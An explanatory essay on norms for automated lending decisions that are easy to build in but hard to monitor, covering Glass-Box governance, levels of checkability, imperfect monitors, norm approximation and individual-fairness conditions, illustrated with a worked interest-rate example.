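# Norms that are easy to build into a decision system and hard to monitor

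## The claim and the mortgage example behind it

Banks and public agencies that use software to make decisions about people usually want it to follow certain rules. Checking that the running system follows a rule can be much harder than building the rule in. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) gives a two-sentence example from mortgage lending. A lender can train a neural network on its own past decisions, and the network will then tend to treat new applicants much as the lender treated similar ones before. It is far harder to establish that no applicant's outcome ever differs from those of similar applicants by more than a set amount.

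### Basic terms

A norm here is a rule about what a decision system must, may or must not do. The word comes from social life, where norms are the rules for what a community allows, requires or forbids, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, distinguishes these norms from statistical norms, which describe what normally happens. In lending, for example, a bank's records may show that it has refused most self-employed applicants for ten years, even if it has no rule requiring this.

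The decision system is everything that turns an application into a decision, including the model, the rules around it and any human who can override it. *Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) describes one at a large US commercial bank. A scorecard adds up points for a borrower's characteristics and rates the borrower's risk on a scale from 1 to 15. A manager then reviews the file and can change the rating, and the bank relies on the manager's rating when it decides whether to lend. Across 37,449 ratings from 2010 to 2018, managers often departed from the scorecard, usually towards higher risk and in some cases from 7 to 13. Anyone who checked only the scorecard would have missed those changes.

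A learned model is a function fitted to past examples, and the fitting is called training. The lender supplies old applications and its staff's decisions on them, and a program adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs are close to those decisions. A neural network is one such function, built from layers of simple units that each combine outputs from the previous layer. Any lending policy in the model comes from the examples rather than from rules someone wrote line by line.

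A precedent is an earlier decision with which someone compares a new one. The term comes from law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that a precedent in a common-law system binds later courts when the facts of the new case are the "same", even if the earlier court got the law wrong. A case that is merely similar serves as an analogy. No two cases are identical, so lawyers and philosophers dispute what counts as the same. A court can also decline to follow a precedent by pointing to a relevant difference in the facts. A lender's old decisions do not bind it as precedents bind courts, but a norm with a fixed test of similarity and a fixed limit on differences is in one way stricter than the courts' practice, because no one can argue afterwards that some further fact set two applicants apart.

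A monitor is a person or program that observes a system in operation and reports whether it keeps to a norm. A breach is a decision, or a pair of decisions, that breaks the norm. Onnes insists that monitoring is a technical operation and that people must decide beforehand what the monitor should look for. Her example is a bank that wants its loan decisions to stay fair. The training data may not define fairness, so the monitor has to get a definition from somewhere else.

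### The Glass-Box approach

Aler Tubella and colleagues observe that outsiders often cannot look inside a decision system. The algorithm may be hard to explain, the owner may want to protect trade secrets, or disclosure may violate somebody's privacy. They therefore propose setting explicit norms for the system's inputs and outputs, without examining its inner workings. If the inputs and outputs stay within those norms, one may say that the system adheres to a given value in a given context.

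The work has two stages. In the interpretation stage, people translate a value such as fairness into norms, and the norms into concrete requirements on inputs and outputs. Each step takes the form "X counts as Y in context C". A mortgage lender might decide that monthly payments below a set share of income count as affordable in the context of home loans. A second relation, "for the sake of", links each requirement to the norm or value it serves. The result is a hierarchy with values at the top and checkable requirements at the bottom, so a reader who dislikes the lender's idea of fairness can see where to object.

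In the observation stage, somebody compares the system's behaviour with the lowest-level requirements. Aler Tubella and colleagues allow several methods, including mathematical proof, simulation and monitoring in use. They stress that a monitor can work from inputs and outputs without knowing how the system works internally, so the same norms could apply to a neural network and to a program of hand-written rules.

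The name "glass box" is easy to misunderstand because Golibersuch, Towne and Wiebe, in *GENIUS Automated Underwriting System* (1995), had already used it for a mortgage-insurance program whose reasoning its users could read. In the 2019 version, the reasoning can stay hidden, and only the norms around it have to be visible. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) objects that a focus on measurable requirements limits the approach to technical compliance, although an AI system also includes the people and institutions around it. The managers who overrode the scorecard show that this objection is fair, but it does not address the narrower problem that some requirements are measurable in principle and still hard to check.

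### The claim

In discussing the observation stage, Aler Tubella and colleagues explain that a norm can be enforced only if a machine can verify it quickly and with the limited resources available. They point out that this requirement need not apply when designing a system, so some norms might be easy to implement and hard to monitor. Their example is a neural network trained on all of a lender's mortgage decisions from recent years. They write that this training can give the lender "an implementation not to deviate from decisions in similar cases". But it is "not easy to monitor or govern" whether the lender's decisions ever differ from those in similar cases by more than a certain percentage.

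The norm changes between the two halves of the claim. The network implements "do not deviate from similar cases", with no number and no guarantee that it will succeed every time. The monitor has to confirm a stricter norm, which includes a number and the word "never". This change alone may explain some of why the norm is easier to build in than to check. The claim is also modest, since "not easy" is well short of impossible.

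Aler Tubella and colleagues assert both halves of the claim without testing either. They don't train a network, build a monitor or measure the resources needed, and they leave technical implementations to later work. A short workshop version, *Governance by Glass-box*, has the same passage almost word for word, also without a test.

The first half of the claim has some history behind it. In 1988 Collins and colleagues trained a system of several neural networks on the past judgements of mortgage-insurance underwriters, the people who decide whether a loan is an acceptable risk. The system agreed closely with human underwriters on cases it had not seen. *The Day of Brain-Like Computers Is Dawning*, a Reuters story in the Los Angeles Times that year, listed a network that judged mortgage loans among at least four neural-network applications already in use. Its developer, Nestor Inc., called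 it much more consistent than human underwriters, though Nestor was describing its own product. GE's mortgage-insurance business tried neural networks and gave them up. It then built GENIUS, the program mentioned above, which learned from experts' example decisions within a hand-made hierarchy of considerations. Golibersuch and colleagues report that in its first month underwriters agreed with 98% of its recommendations to approve. Lenders are still interested in automating underwriting. *Truist Touts Success With AI in Underwriting* (Ivey, 2026) reports that the US bank Truist uses an AI tool in underwriting while people validate the results.

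But agreeing with past decisions is not quite the same as treating similar cases alike. Collins and colleagues examined the disagreements between their system and the underwriters, and found that underwriters often disagreed with one another and applied their own guidelines inconsistently. If the records include two very similar applicants, one approved and one refused, a network that reproduces both decisions has learned to treat similar applicants differently.

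A model can also agree with past decisions most of the time and still make large individual errors. Harding and Vasconcelos trained a neural network on bank managers' ratings, and it matched them 93% of the time. A random forest, which takes a vote among 500 decision trees, matched just under 96%. The gap in accuracy was small, yet the network's root mean square error, a measure that penalises big mistakes heavily, was about 37% higher than the forest's. Harding and Vasconcelos conclude that when the network missed, it tended to land several notches away from the manager's choice. The study covered commercial loans and compared a model with a manager, not one borrower with another, so it gives no breach rate for a norm about similar mortgage applicants. It does show a model that followed past decisions closely in most cases but strayed far from them in a few, and those few are the cases that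 matter for a norm containing the word "never".

### One applicant or many

*Governance by Glass-Box* later returns to the mortgage example to show how much depends on the choice of norm. Aler Tubella and colleagues begin with at least three views of what "fair" could mean in mortgage lending. The first is that a decision should be fair between the bank and the customer, so the bank should not have to run a high risk of losing its money, and a customer who can afford a mortgage should get one. The second is that decisions should be fair between customers, so two people in comparable situations should get the same decision. The third is that decisions should stay fair over time, so a bank should not drastically change its policy overnight without warning.

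One suggested norm for fairness between bank and customer is that the bank should grant a mortgage if the monthly payments are less than 30% of the customer's expected income. If an applicant expects to earn $5,000 a month and the payments would be $1,400, or 28% of income, refusing the loan would breach the norm. The bank may still lend above the 30% line, for instance to someone whose income is high enough to leave plenty after the payments. This is a single-decision norm, meaning that a monitor can check it by looking at one decision alone. The monitor needs only the expected income, the monthly payments and the bank's decision, which are all in one file.

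The suggested norm for fairness between customers is that those in the same five-year age bracket, whose incomes differ by no more than $100 a month, should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. This norm is pairwise, meaning that it concerns how two decisions relate, so no single file can show whether the bank has followed it. Whether a harsh-looking refusal or a sensible-looking approval breaches the norm depends on how the bank decided comparable applications. Aler Tubella and colleagues note that monitoring it requires data about many applicants within a given period and region.

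They also warn that the test of similarity can introduce bias. If the bank looks at expected income over ten years instead of one, permanent staff gain an advantage over temporary staff. Collecting better information also raises questions of privacy, such as whether the bank may ask a couple expecting a child if they plan to go part-time and live on 75% of their present income. A possible compromise in the paper is for customers to give the bank the same information they give the tax agency and nothing more. Any such limit also reduces the facts a monitor can use to compare two applicants.

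Aler Tubella and colleagues think the scenario becomes far more complex once the interest rate has to be fair as well as the decision to grant the mortgage. A cap at one and a half times the central bank's rate is easy to check, but it becomes very difficult to maintain when that rate falls to zero. A cap also doesn't ensure fairness between customers. If the central bank's rate is 4%, the cap is 6%, and a lender could charge two nearly identical borrowers 4.5% and 5.9% without exceeding it. Comparing each decision with all the bank's earlier ones would address this directly, but Aler Tubella and colleagues expect it to be very inefficient, since someone must first determine which customers are similar. This is the closest they come to explaining why such norms are hard to monitor.

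A year later, three of the four researchers and a new co-author returned to this kind of norm in *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020). They discuss Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. The German competition authority cleared Lufthansa. They suggest that a suitable norm for such a system would keep the price range of each fare tier within 30% of the average for the same tier, on the same route and day, over the previous five years. This norm also compares new decisions with old ones and limits the difference, but the comparison is much easier because tier, route and date can be matched exactly, while mortgage applicants are only more or less similar.

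Even so, the same paper warns that checking every decision could slow a system down considerably and cost a good deal. The authors think it may be cheaper to check only contested decisions. That would suit the 30%-of-income rule, because a refused applicant knows her own income. It would suit the rule about comparable customers less well, because a borrower who cannot see what others got has little reason to complain. The 2020 paper still calls for real-world implementations.

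### A running example

A hypothetical lender trains a neural network on its past mortgage decisions and lets the network set the interest rate for each new borrower. The lender also adopts a norm that comparable applicants must get rates within 0.25 percentage points of each other, a limit called the margin. Two applicants are comparable if they are close enough by a measure the lender wrote down in advance, which might use age, income and loan size, as above. In the original claim, the margin is only "a certain percentage"; this example uses percentage points to avoid ambiguity about what the percentage is relative to.

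Suppose the network offers Anna 6.10%, Ben 6.30% and Carla 6.40%, and that all three are comparable. Anna's and Ben's rates differ by 0.20 points and Ben's and Carla's by 0.10, both within the margin. Anna's and Carla's rates differ by 0.30 points, which is a breach. Carla's file alone doesn't show the breach, because the same 6.40% would have been allowed if Anna had gone to another bank.

Building this system takes a set of old decisions and some computing time, and the network may well give most comparable applicants similar rates. The monitor has to find out whether the rates for every comparable pair are within 0.25 points of each other. The difficulty may lie in the norm, which covers every such pair and allows no exceptions. It may lie in the model, if nearly identical applicants get different rates for reasons that nobody chose. Or it may lie in what the monitor can observe, since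 a monitor that receives only the final rates cannot tell which applicants were comparable. The 2019 passage does not separate these possible causes, and a lender that wants to fix the problem has to know how much each contributes.

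## When a norm can be checked

### Verifiable and computational checks

The 2019 claim rests on two properties of a check. Both come from older work on multi-agent systems, in which several programs, often with different owners, interact under shared rules. Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum (2004), in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, call a check verifiable if a machine can carry it out with the time and resources available. They call it computational if a machine can carry it out at any moment, quickly and with few resources. Many checks are verifiable but not computational. For example, a machine could add up every payment a bank has ever received, but doing so before each new loan would take too long.

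The 2004 paper assumes that the institution running the platform can neither see inside nor control the programs that use it. An outsider who monitors a lender is in roughly the same position. One of the paper's examples is the norm that a police officer should not hold more sensitive information than an investigation needs. This norm is easy to state, but it is hard to determine when an officer has too much.

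Aler Tubella and colleagues treat the two properties as conditions for enforcing a norm at all. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues instead use them to sort norms into five levels, and give advice on enforcing the norms at each level. They think a norm can still be enforced when checking it is slow and takes a lot of resources, although the monitor may have to check it later or less often. Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum restated the levels in 2008 with only small changes.

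### The five levels

The easiest norms are those a machine can fully check at any time. In the 2004 example, which concerns access rights, a user may appoint another user only if she has full control of the register. The advice is to check this whenever the need arises. A mortgage norm of this kind, also from the Glass-Box paper, is that the bank should grant a loan below 70% of the property's execution value, which is roughly what a forced sale would bring. If the customer stopped paying, the bank could then recover its money by selling the property. A $200,000 loan on a property with an execution value of $300,000 is about 67% of that value, so refusing it would breach the norm.

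Some checks are slow only because nobody has prepared for them. An auction house might require every buyer to bid at least once before leaving. Searching the logs of every auction round would be slow, but the check becomes trivial if the platform keeps a list of each buyer's bids. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues advise adding such aids and propose two general ones. An action alarm alerts the monitor when a listed action is about to start, is under way or has finished. A clock trigger signals when a deadline passes, so the monitor doesn't have to check every second. The privacy norm that customers tell the bank only what they tell the tax agency belongs at this level. Combing through old files for forbidden details would be tedious, but an alarm in the application form can catch them when a clerk submits it.

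A machine can run other checks, but they take too long or use too many resources to run at any moment. The advice is to delay them. The monitor can run them when the system is idle, at fixed times such as every night or week, or at random, as airports pick passengers for security checks. The norm that customers of similar age and income should get the same decision on similar loans fits this level if the bank has to compare each decision with all its earlier ones.

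Other norms depend on facts that the system does not hold. A register's administrator may have a duty to correct wrong data, but the system cannot detect which data are wrong without another source. A norm may also require the bank to rely on an applicant's true income. A forged payslip and a genuine one can produce identical files, but an employee who phones the employer can discover the difference. The advice is to delegate these checks, and no others, to people who can find out the facts.

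The norms that are hardest to check concern things the institution cannot observe directly, such as a person's reasoning or a secret message between two auctioneers. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues suggest looking for something observable that may indicate a breach. Suppose a bank forbids its managers to count a couple's plans for a baby against their loan application. A manager who refuses a loan because of such plans can write "insufficient income" in the file. The monitor can check whether this manager overrides the model unusually often for young couples, though a high rate would only be grounds for suspicion.

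The level of the 0.25-point margin norm in the running example depends on the records and on how the lender defines "comparable". If the lender's log holds every applicant's details and rate, and a fixed formula defines similarity, a machine can complete the check by arithmetic, so the norm is verifiable. It is also computational if the monitor can find the comparable cases among many past decisions quickly enough. The norm fits best among the computationally heavy checks that a monitor runs later, though extra data structures might make it easier to check. This agrees with the 2019 claim's "not easy". But if the lender leaves "comparable" to an experienced underwriter's judgement, the check needs a person. If the monitor receives only the final rates, it can at best look for indirect signs.

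A complete check every night can establish that no breach had occurred by the previous evening, but a random check cannot, because it may miss the one pair that breaches the norm. Even the nightly check would find the breach between Anna and Carla only after Carla had received her offer.

### Preventing breaches and detecting them

Stopping Carla's offer in time would require a different kind of mechanism. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues distinguish between preventing breaches by constraining behaviour and detecting breaches so that someone can react. They argue that prevention requires full control over whoever has to follow the norm. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, call prevention "regimentation" and note that it is impossible for some norms. For example, a library cannot make a reader return a book, but it can fine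 a reader who keeps one too long.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that an enforcement program can control from those it can only observe. In the paper's model, the program intercepts each action before it happens and shuts the system down if the action would break the policy. An action is controllable if the program can prevent it this way. A tick of the clock is only observable. The program can enforce a policy that forbids logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can block logins. If a policy instead requires a delivery within three time units of each request, and the fourth tick arrives without one, the program detects the breach but could not have prevented it, because it cannot stop the clock. A lender's promise to answer every application within 30 days has the same structure.

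Giving an enforcer more power over the system can make a norm enforceable. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) work with enforcers that can cause some actions as well as suppress others. If the lender let such a program issue an answer by itself on day 30, the program could keep the promise, although the answer might be a poor one. When a legal rule turns out not to be enforceable, they suggest first trying to let the enforcer observe, cause or suppress more, and only then rewriting the rule or its terms.

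*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes a monitor designed to prevent violations. It sits between an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to choose its actions) and the tools the agent calls, such as an email sender. The monitor labels each step with the personal data it carries and the purpose it serves, compares it with the session's history, and then lets it through, removes unnecessary data or blocks it. The rules come from four principles of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law: consent, use only for declared purposes, collection of no more data than necessary, and erasure on request. If a customer types that she agreed to marketing yesterday, the monitor still blocks the marketing email, because only the application's own consent mechanism can create a record of consent. The monitor doesn't cover duties such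 as assessing privacy risks or reporting data breaches, because these apply to the organisation rather than to a single session.

A lender could put a similar gate between its network and its customers. Before Carla saw the offer of 6.40%, the gate would compare it with Anna's 6.10% and Ben's 6.30% and allow at most 6.35%. But such a gate can block every possible offer. Suppose a new applicant, David, is comparable to two earlier borrowers who are not comparable to each other and who pay 6.00% and 6.60%. No rate is within 0.25 points of both, so David could not receive an offer.

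Preventing violations can also be unwise, even where it is possible. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) discusses a smart home where nobody should open a window while the air conditioner is running. Locking the windows would enforce the norm, but it would frustrate the residents, and no designer can foresee every good reason to open a window. Lenders have the same problem when two applicants match on the written measure but one has a large debt that the measure ignores. If the system detects violations instead of preventing them, a person can consider the case.

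But detection also has costs. In Criado's example, equipment to observe the air conditioner costs 5 units, equipment to observe the window costs 1, and the budget is 5. The owner can therefore directly observe only one of the two things the norm concerns.

### Monitors that cannot always tell

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, specify exactly what such a monitor can establish. They describe a monitor by the yes-or-no tests it can apply to a system's state at each moment. Two states are indistinguishable to the monitor if every test gives the same result for both. A run is a sequence of states, and two runs are indistinguishable if their states are indistinguishable at every step.

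To judge a run, the monitor has to account for every possible run that it cannot distinguish from that one. The verdict is "broken" if all of these runs break the norm, "kept" if none do, and "undefined" if only some do. An imperfect monitor for a norm sometimes has to return "undefined", but a perfect one never does.

One example is a road with a 60 mph limit between two points, where cars travel at exactly 60, 70 or 80. A camera can identify a car's position and whether its speed is above 70. A car at 80 gets the verdict "broken". Cars at 60 and 70 look identical to the camera, so both get "undefined". The camera can therefore catch some speeders but can never confirm that a driver kept to the limit. It would be a perfect monitor for a limit of 70, because whether a monitor is perfect depends on the norm. Letting a monitor check more facts never increases the number of undefined cases and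 may reduce it.

Gaps in what a monitor observes also affect obligations and prohibitions differently. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) explains that a monitor with partial knowledge of people's actions can establish only that someone fulfilled an obligation or violated a prohibition. It cannot conclude that nobody violated a prohibition just because it detected no violation. Criado's monitor likewise treats whatever it has not observed or inferred as unknown rather than false. A monitor that receives only some of a lender's offers might therefore find the breach between Anna and Carla, but it could not establish that the lender had committed no breaches.

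### The closest norm a monitor can fully check

If better equipment is too expensive, the alternative is to change the norm. Alechina and colleagues look for a replacement that the existing monitor can check perfectly. Every breach of the replacement must also be a breach of the original, so that nobody is penalized unfairly. If Viol(n) is the set of runs that break norm n, then n′ is an acceptable approximation when Viol(n′) ⊆ Viol(n), whatever the system's possible runs. The best approximation misses the fewest breaches of the original.

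The method first lists every combination of answers the monitor could receive. For a prohibition, it keeps a combination only if every situation that fits the answers is forbidden. In the road example, the method keeps the answer "above 70" because it fits only a speed of 80, which is forbidden. It drops "70 or below" because that answer fits both 70 and 60, and 60 is allowed. The replacement norm therefore forbids driving above 70. A monitor that enforces it never flags a car at 60, but it misses cars at 70, which the original norm forbids.

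For an obligation, the test is reversed. The method accepts any combination of answers that a compliant situation could produce, so a duty to drive at 60 becomes a duty to drive at 60 or 70. Alechina and colleagues adjust the norm's starting condition and deadline in the same way, always giving the benefit of the doubt to the person who might have broken it.

The number of combinations can double with each new question, so 10 questions give up to 1,024 combinations and 20 give more than a million. Alechina and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. This growth is not an obstacle for a monitor with only a handful of questions, as in the mortgage example.

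### A log with income in bands

Suppose the lender counts two applicants as comparable if their monthly incomes differ by at most $100 and their other details match. The network receives exact incomes, but the monitor reads a log that records them only in bands. Alechina and colleagues designed their method for runs of a system, but it also works with each pair of log entries in place of a run.

If two rates are within 0.25 points of each other, the pair meets the norm regardless of income. The table shows whether pairs with rates further apart meet it, with incomes in whole dollars.

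| Bands in the log | Possible difference in income | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same $500 band | $0 to $499 | Undefined |
| Neighbouring $500 bands | $1 to $999 | Undefined |
| $500 bands further apart | $501 or more | Kept |
| Same $100 band | $0 to $99 | Broken |
| Neighbouring $100 bands | $1 to $199 | Undefined |
| $100 bands further apart | $101 or more | Kept |

With $500 bands, the monitor can never return "broken". Anna may earn $5,040 and Carla $5,090, but the log would look the same if they earned $5,000 and $5,400 and were not comparable. If the monitor must not make unfair accusations, the closest norm it can fully check forbids nothing. It therefore detects less than the speed camera, which can catch cars at 80.

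With $100 income bands, the closest norm is that applicants in the same band, with matching details, must get rates within 0.25 points of each other. Checking this norm would reveal the breach between Anna and Carla. But if Anna earned $5,090 and Carla $5,110, the check would miss the breach, because they would be in different bands even though their incomes were only $20 apart.

Alechina and colleagues describe a similar choice for a long motorway, where an authority can enforce the true speed limit in a few places with accurate cameras, or a looser limit in many places with cheap, less accurate ones. A lender's auditor could likewise ask for exact incomes in a few files or accept income bands in all of them.

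### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A norm is monitorable if a monitor's observations are enough to determine whether the system has kept it. It is implementable if someone can build a system that keeps it. A norm can have either property without the other. Payment records easily show whether any borrower has ever missed a payment, but no bank that makes loans can guarantee that none will. A lender can easily keep information about family plans out of its network by omitting that field from the input, but a monitor that sees only the final decisions cannot confirm that the lender did so.

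A decision is explainable if someone can give an understandable account of how the system reached it. A monitor can check the 70% rule even on a neural network that nobody can explain, because the monitor needs only the loan, the property value and the decision. If a bank uses a simple scorecard but throws away its files, nobody can check afterwards whether comparable borrowers received similar ratings, even though it is easy to explain how the scorecard produces them.

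Hublet and colleagues point out that "enforceable" has two meanings. In law, enforcement usually means that officials end or punish a violation, while in computing it means preventing the violation. The 30-day promise can be monitored, but a program that can only block actions cannot enforce it in the computing sense.

A gate can also enforce a norm without being able to identify breaches of it. For example, a gate might receive incomes only in $500 bands and block any offer more than 0.25 points away from an earlier one in the same or a neighbouring band, provided the other details match. No breach of the margin norm can get past this gate, even though its data don't show which of the blocked offers would have been breaches. Hublet and colleagues call a policy "transparently enforceable" only if an enforcer can ensure compliance while intervening solely when a violation would otherwise follow.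 This gate fails that test because it also blocks offers that the norm allows.

Researchers who study how to check programs as they run also use "monitorable" in narrower senses. *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011) reviews several. In one sense, a property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would permanently settle whether the property holds. The margin norm qualifies, because a future pair of decisions could always break it irreversibly. But as long as the lender keeps making decisions, no record can prove that it will never break the norm, so a strict monitor must answer "don't know" until the first breach. Falcone and colleagues find such answers too uninformative and propose verdicts that also show whether a property currently holds. A lender's monitor could then report that there has been no breach so far,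 but only with adequate records, because waiting does not resolve the undefined verdicts that income bands cause.

### Whether an uncheckable norm is still a norm

One might object that a rule nobody can check is not a norm at all. Grossi and colleagues give this some support when they warn that the concept of a norm becomes empty if every requirement counts as one. They also accept that a norm which cannot be implemented, and which people will therefore ignore, may undermine faith in the whole system of rules. For example, a bank's staff might take its other rules less seriously if they knew that one was only for show.

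Neither point quite applies to the margin norm. The lender has written it down as an explicit limit on its decisions, so it is more than a loose requirement. The lender can also follow the norm, since it has the exact incomes even if the monitor does not. Alechina and colleagues treat norms as descriptions of ideal behaviour that do not depend on how a particular system implements them. Their method needs this assumption because there must be an original norm for a replacement to be close to.

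If a norm existed only when a monitor could check it, as the objection holds, the lender could escape the margin norm by recording incomes in $500 bands instead of $100 bands. Grossi and colleagues prevent this odd result by separating the states that a system should avoid from the means of avoiding them. If one means fails, the designer can try another without changing the norm.

Still, the objection is right about what other people can rely on. Alechina and colleagues observe that those subject to norms need to know which ones are actually in force before they can decide rationally whether to comply. Customers and regulators have a similar interest. A lender with $500 bands in its log can keep to the 0.25-point margin, but it cannot truthfully tell customers or regulators that an outside monitor using that log would catch a breach.

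## What counts as a similar case, and what the margin means

Even with complete records, a monitor cannot check the margin norm until someone has defined "similar". Someone must also decide whether the permitted difference is the same for all comparable applicants or grows as they become less alike. These choices determine which decisions breach the norm, and some can make it impossible to keep.

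### Two ways to write the norm

Call two applicants x and y, and their interest rates f(x) and f(y). The distance d(x, y) is a number that measures how different the applicants are. The norm in the running example is a threshold rule:

If d(x, y) ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ δ.

ε (epsilon) is the largest distance at which two applicants count as comparable, and δ (delta) is the margin. Suppose applicants differ only in monthly income, so the distance between two applicants is the difference between their incomes in dollars. The lender sets ε at $100 and δ at 0.25 percentage points.

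The best-known alternative comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They start from the principle that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. They express it as a Lipschitz condition, which is a mathematical limit on how fast a function can change. With a constant L for the steepest permitted change, it reads:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y), for every pair x and y.

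If L is 0.25 points per $100, the two norms allow the same difference only between applicants whose incomes are exactly $100 apart.

| Difference in monthly income | Largest difference in rate, threshold rule | Largest difference in rate, Lipschitz condition |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.25 points | 0 |
| $20 | 0.25 points | 0.05 points |
| $100 | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
| $110 | No direct limit | 0.275 points |
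| $400 | No direct limit | 1 point |

Anna's and Carla's rates differ by 0.30 points. If their incomes were $110 apart, the threshold rule would not apply to them, but the difference in rates would still breach the Lipschitz condition. Anna's and Ben's rates differ by 0.20 points, which the threshold rule always allows, but which breaches the Lipschitz condition if their incomes are less than $80 apart.

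The Lipschitz condition allows no sudden jumps, which is a problem for any lender that rounds its rates. Suppose the lender quotes rates in steps of 0.05 points. At some income, one more dollar will move an applicant to the next step, but the condition allows a difference of only 0.0025 points for one dollar. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) uses a looser version that adds a small constant to the permitted difference. A constant of 0.05 points would allow the rounding.

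The margin in the running example is in percentage points. If it were instead 5% of the rate, it would allow a difference of 0.20 points when rates are around 4% and 0.40 points when they are around 8%.

### Edges and chains

The Glass-Box paper's norm for fairness between customers compares people in the same five-year age bracket. If the brackets are 30 to 34 and 35 to 39, an applicant aged 30 is comparable with one aged 34, but someone who turns 35 tomorrow is not comparable with someone who turned 35 today. The lender could charge the last two 6% and 8% without breaching the norm.

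Wider brackets can also make a system look fairer than it is. In *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) trained models on three public datasets after replacing exact details with broader categories, a common way to protect privacy. As the categories became broader, scores for treating similar people alike tended to improve, which Arcolezi and colleagues attribute largely to the inputs becoming more similar. Some measures of fairness between groups got much worse at the same time.

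The lender could avoid brackets by comparing any two people whose details differ by no more than a set amount, as the same Glass-Box norm does for income. This removes the brackets' edges but creates chains of comparable applicants. Suppose 41 applicants want the same loan and match in everything but income, which rises in steps of $100 from $4,000 to $8,000 a month. If applicants $100 apart count as comparable and must get the same yes-or-no answer, the first must get the same answer as the second, the second the same as the third, and so on. All 41 must therefore get the same answer, although the last earns twice as much as the first.

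The chain can also conflict with other norms. If the monthly payments are $1,800, the 30%-of-income rule requires the bank to approve the applicant who earns $6,100. The chain then requires it to approve the applicant who earns $4,000, whose payments would be 45% of income.

If the applicant at $6,000 had gone to another bank, the chain would have a $200 gap in the middle. The lender could then refuse the 20 applicants below the gap and approve the 20 above it. So whether this policy breaches the norm depends on whether one more person happened to apply.

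A margin lets differences add up along the chain. If the margin on interest rates is 0.25 points, the rates at the two ends of the 40 steps may differ by 10 points. The Lipschitz condition gives the same limit directly, since the ends are $4,000 apart. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) lists as a weakness of Dwork's approach that it compares only similar people. The Lipschitz condition does cover every pair, but a limit of 10 points hardly constrains a mortgage lender.

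Dwork and colleagues avoid the all-or-nothing result for yes-or-no decisions by letting the system decide partly at random. Their condition limits the difference between two people's chances of each outcome. The lender could approve nobody at $4,000 and raise the chance of approval by 2.5 percentage points for every extra $100, reaching 100% at $8,000. Neighbours in the chain would then have nearly equal chances.

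Such a lottery is harder to monitor. An applicant at $6,000 would have a 50% chance and one at $6,100 a 52.5% chance, so if the draws are independent, the two would get opposite answers half the time. A monitor that saw only the answers could not tell this from unfair treatment of one applicant, so it would need to see the chances.

Dwork and colleagues also consider comparing chances by their ratio. Approval chances of 1% and 2% differ by one percentage point, as do chances of 50% and 51%. But 2% is twice 1%, so a limit on ratios would treat the first gap as far larger.

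### Which earlier decisions count

The phrase "similar cases" does not specify which cases the monitor should compare. One option is a fixed archive, such as the decisions the lender used to train the network. Each new rate must then be within 0.25 points of the rates in comparable archived cases. But two new borrowers can still get rates more than 0.25 points apart. If the only comparable precedent is a loan at 6.20%, the lender can charge one of them 5.95% and the other 6.45%.

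If the system's own decisions also count as precedents, that gap of 0.50 points is a breach. The order of applications then matters. Anna's 6.10% limits Carla to 6.35%, but if Carla had come first and got 6.40%, Anna would have had to pay at least 6.15%.

Precedents can also conflict. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) calls a collection of cases inconsistent when two precedents give the same facts different outcomes, and notes that adding a case can make a consistent collection inconsistent. If a lender's archive contains an approval and a refusal that are both comparable to a new application, no decision can match both. Collins and colleagues found that underwriters often disagreed with one another, so such conflicts are likely in practice.

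With interest rates, the new applicant's comparable precedents can differ by at most 0.50 points, which is twice the margin. If they differ by more, no rate is permissible. David had this problem because his comparable precedents were at 6.00% and 6.60%. Suppose the borrower at 6.60% earns $5,000 a month, the borrower at 6.00% earns $5,150, and David earns $5,075. The two borrowers' incomes are too far apart for the threshold rule to apply to them, so the archive contains no breach from which the lender could have noticed the problem.

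The Lipschitz condition prevents this trap. The two borrowers are $150 apart, so their rates may differ by at most 0.375 points. They actually differ by 0.60 points, which breaches the condition before David applies. The same reasoning holds in general if the distance between two applicants is never greater than the distance via a third. Let a and b be two precedents, with rates r(a) and r(b), and let x be a new applicant. Under precedent a, x's rate must be at least r(a) − L × d(x, a), and under precedent b, it can be at most r(b) + L × d(x, b). These limits conflict only if r(a) − r(b) is greater than L × (d(x, a) + d(x, b)). That quantity is at least L × d(a, b), so a and b must already have breached the condition. If an archive satisfies the condition, there is therefore always a permissible rate for the next applicant.

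That guarantee does not help a lender whose archive already contains breaches. The lender could let newer precedents override older ones, or compare each new rate with the average of the comparable rates. Either change would replace the original norm, and the monitor would have to know which norm applied.

Old cases also become less useful for comparison when interest rates change. Suppose the lender charged 3.50% when the central bank's rate was 1%, and now charges a similar borrower 6.50% when it is 4%. The 3-point difference would be a serious breach, although both borrowers pay 2.5 points above the central bank's rate. The lender could apply the margin to this premium instead. That would compare borrowers with each other, unlike a cap at the central bank's rate plus two points, which Aler Tubella and colleagues think might be too loose to guarantee much fairness.

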